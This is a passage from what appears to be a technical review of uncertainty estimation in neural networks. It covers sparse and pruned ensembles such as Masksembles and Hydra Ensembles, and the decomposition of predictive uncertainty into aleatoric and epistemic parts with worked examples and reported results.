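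| Sparse variational dropout | 1.07 | 73% | 75.5% | 21% |

Spike-and-slab inference found every relevant input and no others. A mean-field Gaussian cannot exclude inputs, so it kept 100% of them. Variational dropout predicted almost as accurately as spike-and-slab inference, but its coverage showed that its intervals were far too narrow. This fits the objection that variational dropout's $\sigma$ is not the width of a posterior.

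The ranking of the intervals was the same when a dense network generated the data, with coverage of 97.5%, 91.4% and 76.4%, so it did not depend on the advantage a sparse prior has when the true model is sparse. Selection was less accurate on a harder function with 5 relevant inputs out of 200, where the method chose almost no irrelevant inputs but missed 16% of the relevant ones. Under the prior used there, the expected number of active parameters was less than one out of 1,527, so the method could easily miss an input with a weak effect.

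The network remains random at test time, when Bai and colleagues average 30 networks, each with its own mask and weights. However, a weight that the data don't constrain keeps its prior, under which it is almost certainly zero. The corner pixels of a digit would therefore contribute almost no uncertainty, as after signal-to-noise pruning, though here the assumption is explicit. The masks for different weights are also independent. If two inputs are copies, the data may show that the network needs exactly one of them without showing which. Independent masks with probabilities of one half would, half the time, keep both inputs or neither. Variational inference tends to avoid these combinations by settling on one input, and the resulting posterior shows no uncertainty about the choice.

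### Random masks in a language model

Training a probability for every weight of a large language model would be expensive. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, put masks on a much smaller set of components. They start from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to specialize a trained model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a trainable correction made of a few simple matrices, each the product of one column $b_j$ and one row $a_j$. Zhang and colleagues use eight of these and give each a random switch $z_j$:

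$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{8} z_j\, b_j a_j$$

After training, the columns and rows are fixed and only the switches remain random. The method, DALorRA, learns the probability of each switch by variational inference with the Gumbel-Softmax, draws ten sets of switches for every question and averages the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, it adds 520 trainable numbers to LoRA's 4.5 million. BLoB, a method that fits Gaussians to part of the correction, adds 2.1 million.

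The table shows accuracy and calibration error on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The last column gives the calibration error on college physics questions after training on a different set of science questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 81.1% | 16.4% | 38.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 81.6% | 13.7% | 33.1% |
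| Deep ensemble | 82.6% | 13.5% | 26.8% |
| BLoB | 80.9% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| DALorRA | 81.7% | 5.6% | 15.5% |

DALorRA had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error in eight of ten test settings. It came third in the other two, college chemistry and physics, which had the largest change of subject. Removing a fixed number of components at random gave worse results than learning the probabilities, and the best number differed between tasks. On one dataset, training took 0.72 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, but answering questions took 7.8 times as long because of the repeated runs.

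Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing each random switch with its average value, which requires only one run per question, and report that calibration remained competitive. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training with random switches, which discourages overfitting, and not from disagreement between the sampled models. They interpret the distribution over switches as epistemic uncertainty, but the multiple-choice results, like those for IVON, depend only on the averaged prediction. On open-ended trivia questions, they used agreement between sampled answers as the confidence score. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 81.9% for BLoB. The variation between samples was therefore informative on that task, but no more so than with BLoB's Gaussian weights.

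## Building an ensemble from pruned copies of one network

Hayou and colleagues found that very different masks can produce about equally accurate networks, but their method keeps only one mask. Several other methods keep more, typically three to eight. Each mask defines a smaller network that serves as one ensemble member, and the user estimates uncertainty from the members' averaged prediction or from their disagreement. The masks stay fixed, so each member can adapt to its own mask during training. Dropout prevents this by continually drawing new masks.

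### Masks with a chosen overlap

In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) attribute the weak uncertainty estimates of Monte Carlo dropout to its masks. Two dropout masks usually share many units, and every unit has to work with every other unit at some point in training. Both effects make the sampled predictions too similar.

Masksembles fixes $N$ masks before training, each of which keeps $M$ units of a layer. The algorithm writes out $N$ rows of $M \times S$ zeros, turns $M$ random entries in each row into ones, and deletes any position that no mask uses. A unit in one mask also appears in another with probability $1/S$, so two masks share $M/S$ units on average. Dividing this by the number of units they use between them gives their overlap:

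$$\frac{M/S}{2M - M/S} = \frac{1}{2S - 1}$$

At $S = 1$, all the masks are identical and the result is a single ordinary network. At $S = 2$, the overlap between masks is a third. As $S$ grows further, the masks stop sharing units and the members become separate networks, as in a deep ensemble. If the number of masks $N$ grows without limit instead, training practically never uses a mask twice, which amounts to Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of $1 - 1/S$. Between these extremes, each training example gets one of the masks at random, and at test time the network runs once per mask.

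On CIFAR-10, Masksembles with four masks matched an ensemble of four networks, with 92% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94 for detecting photographs of house numbers. Dropout reached 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.92. Masksembles used 2.3 times as many weights as a single network, compared with four times for the ensemble, and trained in 16 minutes rather than the ensemble's 40.

On ImageNet, Durasov and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed, so members that overlapped less were also smaller. Accuracy fell from 72% at an overlap of 0.7 to 70% at 0.2, while the calibration error improved from 0.03 to 0.02. An ensemble of four full-size networks also had a calibration error of 0.02 and reached 74% accuracy, but it took 200 hours to train, compared with 70 or less for Masksembles.

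### Complementary copies of a trained network

Masksembles trains all its members together from the start. In *Prune and Tune Ensembles*, Whitaker and Whitley (2022) instead start from a trained network, which can be one that somebody else trained. They make two copies, remove a random half of the weights from one, and remove the other half from the second. Repeating this with new random halves gives as many pairs as the user wants. They then train each copy briefly, raising the learning rate steeply and lowering it again to move the copies away from the original network and from one another.

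Complementary masks can represent uncertainty about which of two duplicate inputs the network should use, which independent masks handle badly. If the masks happen to give one input to each child, both children can fit the data, and their disagreement on a new case where the inputs differ is epistemic. But a random split separates any particular pair of weights only half the time, and the method has no way to identify which pairs should be separated.

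On CIFAR-10, Whitaker and Whitley trained the parent for 140 passes through the data and six children for 10 passes each. The children's averaged prediction was 96.5% accurate with a calibration error of 0.005. In published results for the same design, Monte Carlo dropout reached 95.9% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.024, and four separately trained networks, which took 800 passes, reached 96.6% and 0.010. The separate networks were more accurate on corrupted images, at 77.9% against the children's 76.2%.

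*Stochastic Subnetwork Annealing* (Whitaker and Whitley, 2024) makes the masks random again during part of the further training. Each pruned weight has a chance of reappearing, and that chance is gradually lowered to zero. Starting with a chance of 40% to 60% worked best. With 98% of the weights removed at random, this method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, by up to 6 points over pruning everything at once. Because the final masks are fixed, the randomness helps train the members but adds nothing to the spread of their predictions.

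### Hydra Ensembles

Removing scattered weights rarely makes a network faster, because the hardware still processes the full grid of weights. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) removes whole components instead. A transformer divides an image into patches and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute how much information each patch should take from the others, followed by a small fully connected network that processes each patch separately. The image classifier in the main tests has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

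Hydra Ensembles makes three copies of a trained transformer and removes different attention heads from each, leaving an average of 8 per layer. It fine-tunes the copies separately, then merges them into one model. The merged model keeps each copy's heads separate but averages the weights of their fully connected layers. This averaging barely changed accuracy or the detection of unfamiliar images.

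Gabetni and colleagues choose which heads to remove in two ways. Taylor pruning multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss would change without that weight, then removes the heads with the smallest totals. The second method comes from research on "circuits", parts of a network that perform a recognizable function. It switches off each head in turn, measures the effect on a validation score, removes the head whose absence leaves the best score, and repeats. Removing 48 of 144 heads this way takes 5,784 evaluations. The score can be accuracy, the AUROC for detecting a set of unfamiliar images, or the average of the two.

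The ImageNet results below include single pruned networks. In these networks, the circuit method chose the heads by the average score. The last column is the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unfamiliar images | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67% | 84.40% | 0.71 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.30% | 83.70% | 0.73 |
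| Deep ensemble of 3 | 82.19% | 85.48% | 0.65 |
| One network, Taylor pruning | 80.68% | 84.38% | 0.79 |
| One network, circuit pruning | 80.22% | 85.71% | 0.77 |
| Hydra Ensemble, Taylor | 81.20% | 85.36% | 0.75 |
| Hydra Ensemble, circuit | 80.88% | 86.29% | 0.74 |

The circuit version detects unfamiliar images best, but it is less accurate than the deep ensemble and assigns worse probabilities than the unpruned single network. Most of its detection advantage is already present in a single circuit-pruned network, which beats the deep ensemble at detection without any disagreement between members to draw on. On CIFAR-100, the single circuit-pruned network had a slightly higher AUROC than the three combined, 89.77% against 89.43%.

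The comparison also favours the circuit method, because it chose its heads using examples of unfamiliar images and the deep ensemble had none. Gabetni and colleagues sensibly left that set of images out of the final test, but the method still had information that its rivals lacked. Its lead came from unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet's, where it scored 81.39% against the deep ensemble's 78.77%. On more obviously different images, the deep ensemble scored higher, with 92.20% against 91.19%.

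Hydra's speed depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a compact 16-bit format, the merged model took 1.07 times as long as a single network, while the deep ensemble took three times as long. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the merged model took about 2.6 times as long, which is close to the increase in computation from 17.6 to 46.2 billion operations. Gabetni and colleagues attribute the 16-bit result to specialized graphics hardware and a faster attention routine. They timed batches of only four images, so the advantage might shrink on a processor that is already fully occupied. The merged model saves memory regardless of number format, hardware or batch size, since it has 116 million weights, compared with 87 million for one network and 260 million for three.

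### What pruning does to calibration

Pruning can make a network's predicted probabilities worse even before the pruned copies are combined into an ensemble. Gabetni and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions, without retraining it after pruning. Accuracy and calibration error are averages over nine datasets, and the AUROC is for images unlike those in ImageNet.

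| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 73.65% | 8.68% | 70.76% |
| Unpruned, temperature scaling | 73.65% | 4.03% | 70.76% |
| One network, Taylor pruning | 60.75% | 13.76% | 67.44% |
| One network, circuit pruning | 71.91% | 4.00% | 76.88% |
| Hydra Ensemble, circuit | 74.00% | 3.49% | 76.82% |

Taylor pruning did serious harm here and the circuit method did not, but the two methods chose from different sets of heads. Both removed 24. Taylor pruning took all of them from the 144 heads in the part of the model that processes images, while the circuit method could choose from 240 across the image and text parts. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one fitted number, improved calibration nearly as much as the Hydra Ensemble without any pruning.

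Taylor pruning does not always worsen calibration, either. When Gabetni and colleagues pruned the ImageNet classifier without fine-tuning it, accuracy fell from 80.67% to 66.46%, but the calibration error stayed at 0.01 because the network's confidence fell by roughly as much as its accuracy. Fine-tuning then restored the accuracy.

They also offer a theoretical reason to distrust pruned networks on noisy images. Let $\delta$ be the change that pruning makes to the weights, $g$ the gradient of the loss on noisy data, and $H_n$ and $H_t$ the matrices that describe how the loss curves on noisy and clean test data. Pruning then widens the gap between the noisy and the clean loss by approximately

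$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top (H_n - H_t)\,\delta$$

Their proposition says that this is never negative, given four assumptions:

- The trained weights minimize the loss on both the training data and the clean test data.
- Pruning changes the weights only slightly.
- The change does not point in a direction that lowers the noisy loss, so $g^\top\delta \ge 0$.
- The noisy loss curves more steeply than the clean loss in every direction.

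The last two assumptions make the two terms of the formula non-negative, so the proposition depends almost entirely on them. Gabetni and colleagues checked them for Taylor pruning. The first term was positive on both datasets they tried, at 1.19 for CIFAR-100 and 0.37 for ImageNet. For the curvature, they had enough compute for only the diagonal of each matrix. The differences were positive, but this is weaker than the assumption requires. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has a positive diagonal but curves downwards in the direction (1, −1). A change that lowers accuracy by 14 points is also hard to call slight. The proposition is about loss, so even if every assumption held, it would not show that calibration or epistemic uncertainty gets worse.

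The evidence on individual heads is more direct. For each head in the last layer, Gabetni and colleagues averaged the output over familiar images and over unfamiliar ones, then measured the distance between the two averages. The mean distance was 2.26 for the heads that survived pruning for detection and 1.75 for all the heads of the full network. In plots of the six most important heads, handwritten digits are well separated from the familiar photographs, whereas the two groups overlap in plots of the six least important heads.

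They conclude that some heads are highly specialized for uncertainty and that removing them is particularly harmful, but the measured effect is modest. Choosing heads for detection instead of accuracy raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 80.80% to 81.89% and lowered accuracy from 73.41% to 71.11%. Dropping the heads with the least separation would also raise the average distance even if the remaining heads did not change. Still, Taylor pruning and the circuit method had only 25% of their selected heads in common, so a rule designed to preserve accuracy can easily discard heads that help with detection.

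### Whether lower uncertainty is better

*Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* found that removing 30% of the weights in the fully connected layers increased total uncertainty. An earlier workshop abstract of the study reported that removing 40% decreased it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (Mohan and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same work, also reports an increase, so the abstract's claim is best set aside.

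Raising or lowering a network's uncertainty is an improvement only if it brings the estimated chance of error closer to the actual error rate. A network that gets 10% of galaxies wrong but puts its average chance of error at 5%, for example, should be less certain. Mohan and colleagues therefore grouped galaxies with similar uncertainty scores and compared each group's average score with its error rate, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. Pruning by signal-to-noise ratio increased the average mismatch from 9.7% to 14.4% for total uncertainty and from 10.8% to 13.9% for the aleatoric score. The mismatch for the epistemic score barely changed, from 16.4% to 16.8%.

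Accuracy had not changed significantly, so the extra uncertainty did not correspond to extra mistakes. A second rule, which also uses how much each weight's gradient varied in training, did less damage when it removed 60% of the weights, and it slightly improved the epistemic score's match, to 15.3%. With only 104 galaxies in the test set, differences of about a point mean little.

### The scores behind the detection results

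Whether a high AUROC for unfamiliar inputs shows that an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty depends on the score used. Gabetni and colleagues used the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, and Durasov and colleagues describe that score and the entropy of the averaged prediction. Both scores mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because averaging hides whether the members agree. In a two-class problem, three members' average probability for one class is 0.5 whether they all predict 0.5 or predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

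Mutual information does distinguish these cases. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, which is zero in the first case and 0.35 bits in the second. Gabetni and colleagues report it in an appendix as a measure of diversity. For a deep ensemble, it averaged 0.06 on familiar images and 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. For a Hydra Ensemble with three random selections of heads from one circuit ranking, it averaged 0.05 and 0.12. The deep ensemble's disagreement rose much more on unfamiliar images, even though Hydra had the better AUROC with the other score. When the Hydra members shared the same heads and differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning, their mutual information was 0.00 on both kinds of image, so nearly all the disagreement in the first Hydra Ensemble came from the choice of heads.

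Even if mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs well, that would show only that the epistemic score responds to them. A clean split also requires the score to stay low on inputs that are merely ambiguous, which needs separate tests. Of these studies, only the radio-galaxy work calculated both scores for each image. Mohan and colleagues trained a network on clear examples of two types of galaxy, then gave it hybrids with features of both. The aleatoric and epistemic scores rose together. Hybrids are both ambiguous and missing from the training set, so both scores should rise if each measures its own kind of uncertainty, but they would also rise if both measured a mixture of the two.

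## Computing separate aleatoric and epistemic numbers

Variational draws, dropout masks and pruned copies all produce a set of predictions for the same input. Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that generates these predictions from the measure that summarizes them, because most measures work with any sampling method. But if the sampled networks vary too little, the epistemic number will be too small under any measure.

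### Splitting a variance in regression

Suppose that sampled network $t$, one of $T$, predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Pick a network at random and draw an outcome $y$ from its bell curve. The variance of $y$ is the average of $y^2$ minus the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$. For network $t$ alone, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_t^2 + \mu_t^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\sigma_t^2 + \mu_t^2\big) - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

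This is the law of total variance. If three networks predict means of 4, 5 and 6 with variances of 1, 2 and 3, the aleatoric part is 2, the epistemic part is 0.67 and the total is 2.67. The epistemic part depends only on the means, so two networks that both predict a mean of 5 have an epistemic variance of zero, even if one predicts a noise variance of 1 and the other predicts 9.

### Predicting the noise

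The formula needs a noise variance from every sampled network, whereas the original Monte Carlo dropout used one constant for all inputs. Nix and Weigend had trained networks to predict a variance for each input in 1994. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, combined this idea with dropout. Their network has one output for the mean and another for the variance, and the basic training loss is

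$$\frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)$$

The network can learn $\sigma^2$ without noise labels because, for a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error on similar inputs. A large variance shrinks the first term, so a mislabelled example has less influence on the fit. It also raises the second term, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting high noise everywhere. In practice the network predicts $\log\sigma^2$, which can take any value and avoids division by zero.

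Kendall and Gal used 50 dropout passes per image and, for their vision tasks, a version of the loss based on absolute errors. They trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs in Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes, and also tested them on indoor scenes.

| Training images | Test images | Typical error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
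| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | Indoor scenes | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | Indoor scenes | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The epistemic variance fell with more training data and rose on unfamiliar scenes, while the aleatoric variance changed little, as the definitions require. But with all the training data, the two variances add up to only 3.3, while the mean squared error was 15.0, so the total variance was far too small if the units match. The network trained on a quarter of the data also had higher epistemic variance on familiar scenes than the network trained on all of it had on unfamiliar indoor scenes. A variance threshold for detecting unfamiliar scenes would therefore not carry over from one trained network to another.

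A second experiment, on labelling the pixels of street scenes, fits the definitions less well. Aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 on street scenes to 0.264 on indoor ones, although Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. They also found that the two kinds of uncertainty, each modelled alone, ranked pixels in much the same way. They suggest that each partly compensates when the other is not modelled.

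### Two faults in training the variance

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$. A well-fitted point with an error of 0.1 and a predicted variance of 0.01 gives a gradient of 10, while a badly fitted point with an error of 1 and a predicted variance of 1 gives a gradient of only 1. Training therefore concentrates on the points that the network already fits. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that this can keep a network from fitting even a simple sine curve. Their network failed to fit the curve after ten million updates, whereas training on squared error fitted it in a hundred thousand.

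This fault affects the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In a simulation of a sliding object, the network predicted high noise for some of the data and practically ignored those points. These were the moments when the object interacted with something, which were hard to predict but not random. The formula would still count their errors as aleatoric.

Seitzer and colleagues' repair, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

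$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2 - 2\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as squared error would. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, both points in the example above have a gradient of size 1. On the sliding object, this setting cut the error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 and improved the log-likelihood from 7.97 to 9.28. On a depth-estimation task, it lowered the error only slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, and worsened the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50. In a small regression test, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2022) found that β-NLL also raised an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty outside the training range but lowered that of a variational network trained with Flipout.

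β-NLL does not fix a second fault. A large network can fit its training answers almost exactly, noise included. The remaining errors are then close to zero, and so is the variance that minimizes the loss. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL on networks that infer the parameters of a simulation. It closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood between standard training and the paper's own method, and the predictions remained overconfident.

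Held-out data can correct the scale of the variance. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit a simple variance function of the network's intermediate layers to held-out examples. For predicting one energy of small molecules, this gave an average negative log-likelihood of −3.46, compared with −2.86 for β-NLL (lower is better). For the molecules' polarizability, it did worse than β-NLL, at −1.04 compared with −1.40. Errors on held-out data include the network's own mistakes as well as the noise, so a variance fitted to them contains some epistemic uncertainty. Adding the spread of the sampled means would count that part twice.

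### Splitting an entropy in classification

For classification, let $p_t$ be the list of class probabilities from network $t$ and $\bar p$ the average of these lists. Writing the first $\bar p_k$ in the entropy of $\bar p$ as an average over networks gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_k p_{tk} \log \bar p_k$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p_{tk}$ inside the sum then separates it into two parts:

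$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information from the previous section. It is the average drop in the label's entropy from learning which sampled network is right, and it is zero only when all the networks make the same prediction.

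The following examples use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats.

| Sampled predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The averaged prediction is 50–50 in both rows. In the first row, every network gives the two classes similar probabilities, as with the disputed mammogram. In the second, each network is fairly confident, but half favour one class and half the other, so more data should help show which half is right.

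### A separate split for each class

Variance also works for classification if each class becomes its own yes-or-no question. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) both develop this version. If $\theta_k$ is the probability that a randomly chosen network gives to class $k$, then

$$\underbrace{\bar p_k (1 - \bar p_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_k(1 - \theta_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

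In the example with two opposing groups, each class has a total uncertainty of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. The epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% for entropy, so percentages from the two measures are not interchangeable.

Adding up the per-class variances gives a single score, but the separate values can be more useful. Suppose one network gives a scan probabilities of 0.8 for normal, 0.1 for benign and 0.1 for malignant, and another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The mutual information is 0.31 nats, but the epistemic variance for "malignant" is zero because both networks give it the same probability. A clinic that mainly cares about cancer can look at that class alone or, as *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* proposes, give it more weight in the sum.

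### Adding noise to the class scores

Although a classifier needs no separate noise output, Kendall and Gal added one so that the network could reduce the influence of mislabelled examples, as it does in regression. For each class, the network predicts a mean $f_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for the raw score, or logit. The program draws many sets of noisy scores $f_k + s_k\varepsilon$, applies the softmax to each set and averages the probabilities. The training loss is the negative log of the correct class's average probability. The draws need little computation because the rest of the network runs only once.

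Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori extend this method from dropout to ensembles and other ways of sampling networks. They apply the regression formula to the scores, taking the average of $s_k^2$ as the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of $f_k$ across networks as the epistemic uncertainty. They recommend at least 100 draws of the noise, because sampling error can change the predicted class with fewer draws.

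For easier reading, they convert each variance into class probabilities and then into an entropy, but they warn that the two entropies do not add up to the total. The "epistemic entropy" also isn't zero when the networks agree. If every network gives two classes equal scores, the epistemic variance is zero, but the corresponding entropy is 0.693 nats because the conversion turns the tied scores into equal probabilities. The variance itself, or the mutual information computed from the networks' final probabilities, is a safer choice for a score that should be zero when the networks agree.

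### A coin with an unknown bias

The split behaves as intended for repeated tosses of one coin, where the posterior can be computed exactly. Let $\theta$ be the probability of heads, with a uniform prior. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior is the Beta distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(h+1, t+1)$. When $h = t = a - 1$, its variance is $1/(8a+4)$.

| Tosses seen | Posterior | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Mutual information (nats) |
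|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.193 |
| 4 heads, 4 tails | Beta(5, 5) | 0.2273 | 0.0227 | 0.048 |
| 499 heads, 499 tails | Beta(500, 500) | 0.2498 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |

The total variance is 0.25 in every row because the averaged probability of heads is always one half. More tosses almost eliminate the epistemic part but leave the next toss just as unpredictable. The aleatoric estimate rises, although the coin has not changed, because it averages $\theta(1-\theta)$ over every bias that is still plausible. With few tosses, these include strongly biased coins, which are less noisy than a fair one. The aleatoric number therefore depends on the amount of data even when the posterior is exact.

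Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a more general version of this pattern. With a correct model and enough data, the mutual information falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. For two classes it is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability. For Beta(5, 5) and a fair coin this gives 0.045, close to the exact 0.048.

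The coin is an easy case because the model is right, the posterior is exact and every toss is evidence about the same probability. A neural network has only an approximate posterior and usually has one observation per input, so it must estimate an input's noise from other inputs that may not be comparable. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) proves that the epistemic term vanishes with unlimited data, but the proof, like the coin example, assumes that the model can represent the truth and that training finds the right parameters.

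### How many samples to draw

With few samples, both epistemic formulas give values that are too low on average. The average prediction comes from the same samples, so it lies closer to them than the true average does. Five independent networks, for example, give 80% of the true variance on average. Multiplying the variance by $T/(T-1)$ removes its bias.

Mutual information has no such universal factor. In the example with two opposing groups, the true value is 0.368 nats. The average estimate is 0.184 with two samples, 0.300 with five and 0.352 with twenty. A 50-pass dropout network can therefore appear to have more epistemic uncertainty than a five-member ensemble simply because it uses more samples. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, use a jackknife correction, which recomputes the entropy with each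 sample left out in turn:

$$T\,H(\bar p) - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{i} H(\bar p_{-i}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

Here $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average without sample $i$. The correction needs no further runs of the network, and it cancels the part of the bias that shrinks as $1/T$. When two samples are drawn at random from the opposing groups, the corrected estimate is zero if they agree and 0.736 if they don't, which averages to the correct 0.368. But 0.736 is more than the largest possible entropy for two classes, so the correction is better suited to comparing averages over many inputs than to judging one input.

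Christensen and colleagues also point out that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With five networks and 1,000 classes, it can reach at most 1.61 nats before correction, although 1,000 classes would allow up to 6.91 nats with enough networks.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates both parts without sampling. It estimates the epistemic variance of a class probability $p$ by the squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights, and the aleatoric part by $p(1-p)$. This assumes that all weights vary independently and by the same amount. In the earlier two-weight example, it would give both inputs a score of 2, although the exact variances were 3.8 and 0.2. On small test problems, the rank correlation between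 the epistemic estimate and an MCMC reference ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. When a language model answered questions, the combined score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63 on a test of common misconceptions and did little better than chance on a trivia test.

### Which number to use

Active learning requires an epistemic score, but ranking examples by mutual information can select different ones from ranking them by variance. By Jain and Bates's approximation, a standard deviation of 0.02 in the predicted probability gives about five times as much mutual information when the probability is 0.05 as when it is 0.5. Mutual information therefore gives more weight than variance does to examples where the networks disagree about a rare outcome.

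In regression, epistemic variance can be zero even when networks disagree about the shape of the outcome distribution. For example, one network might predict a single broad peak while another predicts two narrow peaks with the same overall mean. The mutual information is still positive in such cases, and Guilhoto and colleagues derive a computable lower bound on it. On three test problems where outcomes clustered around several values, choosing examples by this bound did at least as well as every alternative they tried, including variance.

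An epistemic score is also the natural choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro notes that the aleatoric score has no firm meaning far from the training data, because the network learned the noise from that data. The aleatoric score may still be worth testing, because Christensen and colleagues found that it often detected unfamiliar images better than the epistemic score.

Total uncertainty is usually the better score for deciding when to defer to a person, because a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can then help decide where to send the case. One experienced reader may be enough for a clear scan from an unfamiliar machine, but may be no surer than the network about an ambiguous scan.

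## Testing whether the two numbers measure different things

The formulas that split uncertainty return two numbers for any set of predictions, even one made by adding random noise to a single network's output. A pair of scores is disentangled if each responds only to its own source of uncertainty. To check this, an experimenter can vary one source and see which scores change.

### Changing one source at a time

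The experimenter can give some training examples random labels, remove training data, or test the model on inputs unlike its training data. The scores should respond as follows.

| Change | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels on some training examples | rises | stays about the same |
| Fewer training examples | stays about the same | rises |
| Unfamiliar inputs | no defined response | rises |

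A test that changes one kind of uncertainty, epistemic or aleatoric, has to check that the matching score changes and that the other score does not. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) point out that a single total score, reported under two names, would rise whenever either kind of uncertainty did. It would pass every check on the matching score without separating the two kinds.

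Even with exact Bayesian inference, changing one kind of uncertainty can change the score for the other. In the earlier one-weight model with 100 observations, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 raises the posterior variance from 0.010 to 0.038, because noisier observations reveal less about the weight. Mutual information is less affected. After $n$ tosses of a coin, it is about $1/(2n)$, whatever the coin's bias. The aleatoric score can also change for good reason, as it did for the fair coin in the previous section. Some change in the other score is therefore correct, and how much depends on the formula.

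### What a correlation between the scores can show

A low correlation between the two scores is meaningful only if each score also tracks the source of uncertainty it is meant to measure, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with any aleatoric score. Many researchers compute both scores on one test set and treat a low correlation as evidence of separation. In object detection, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 and concludes that this confirms disentanglement. *HybridFlow* (2025) ranks regression methods by how close this correlation is to zero.

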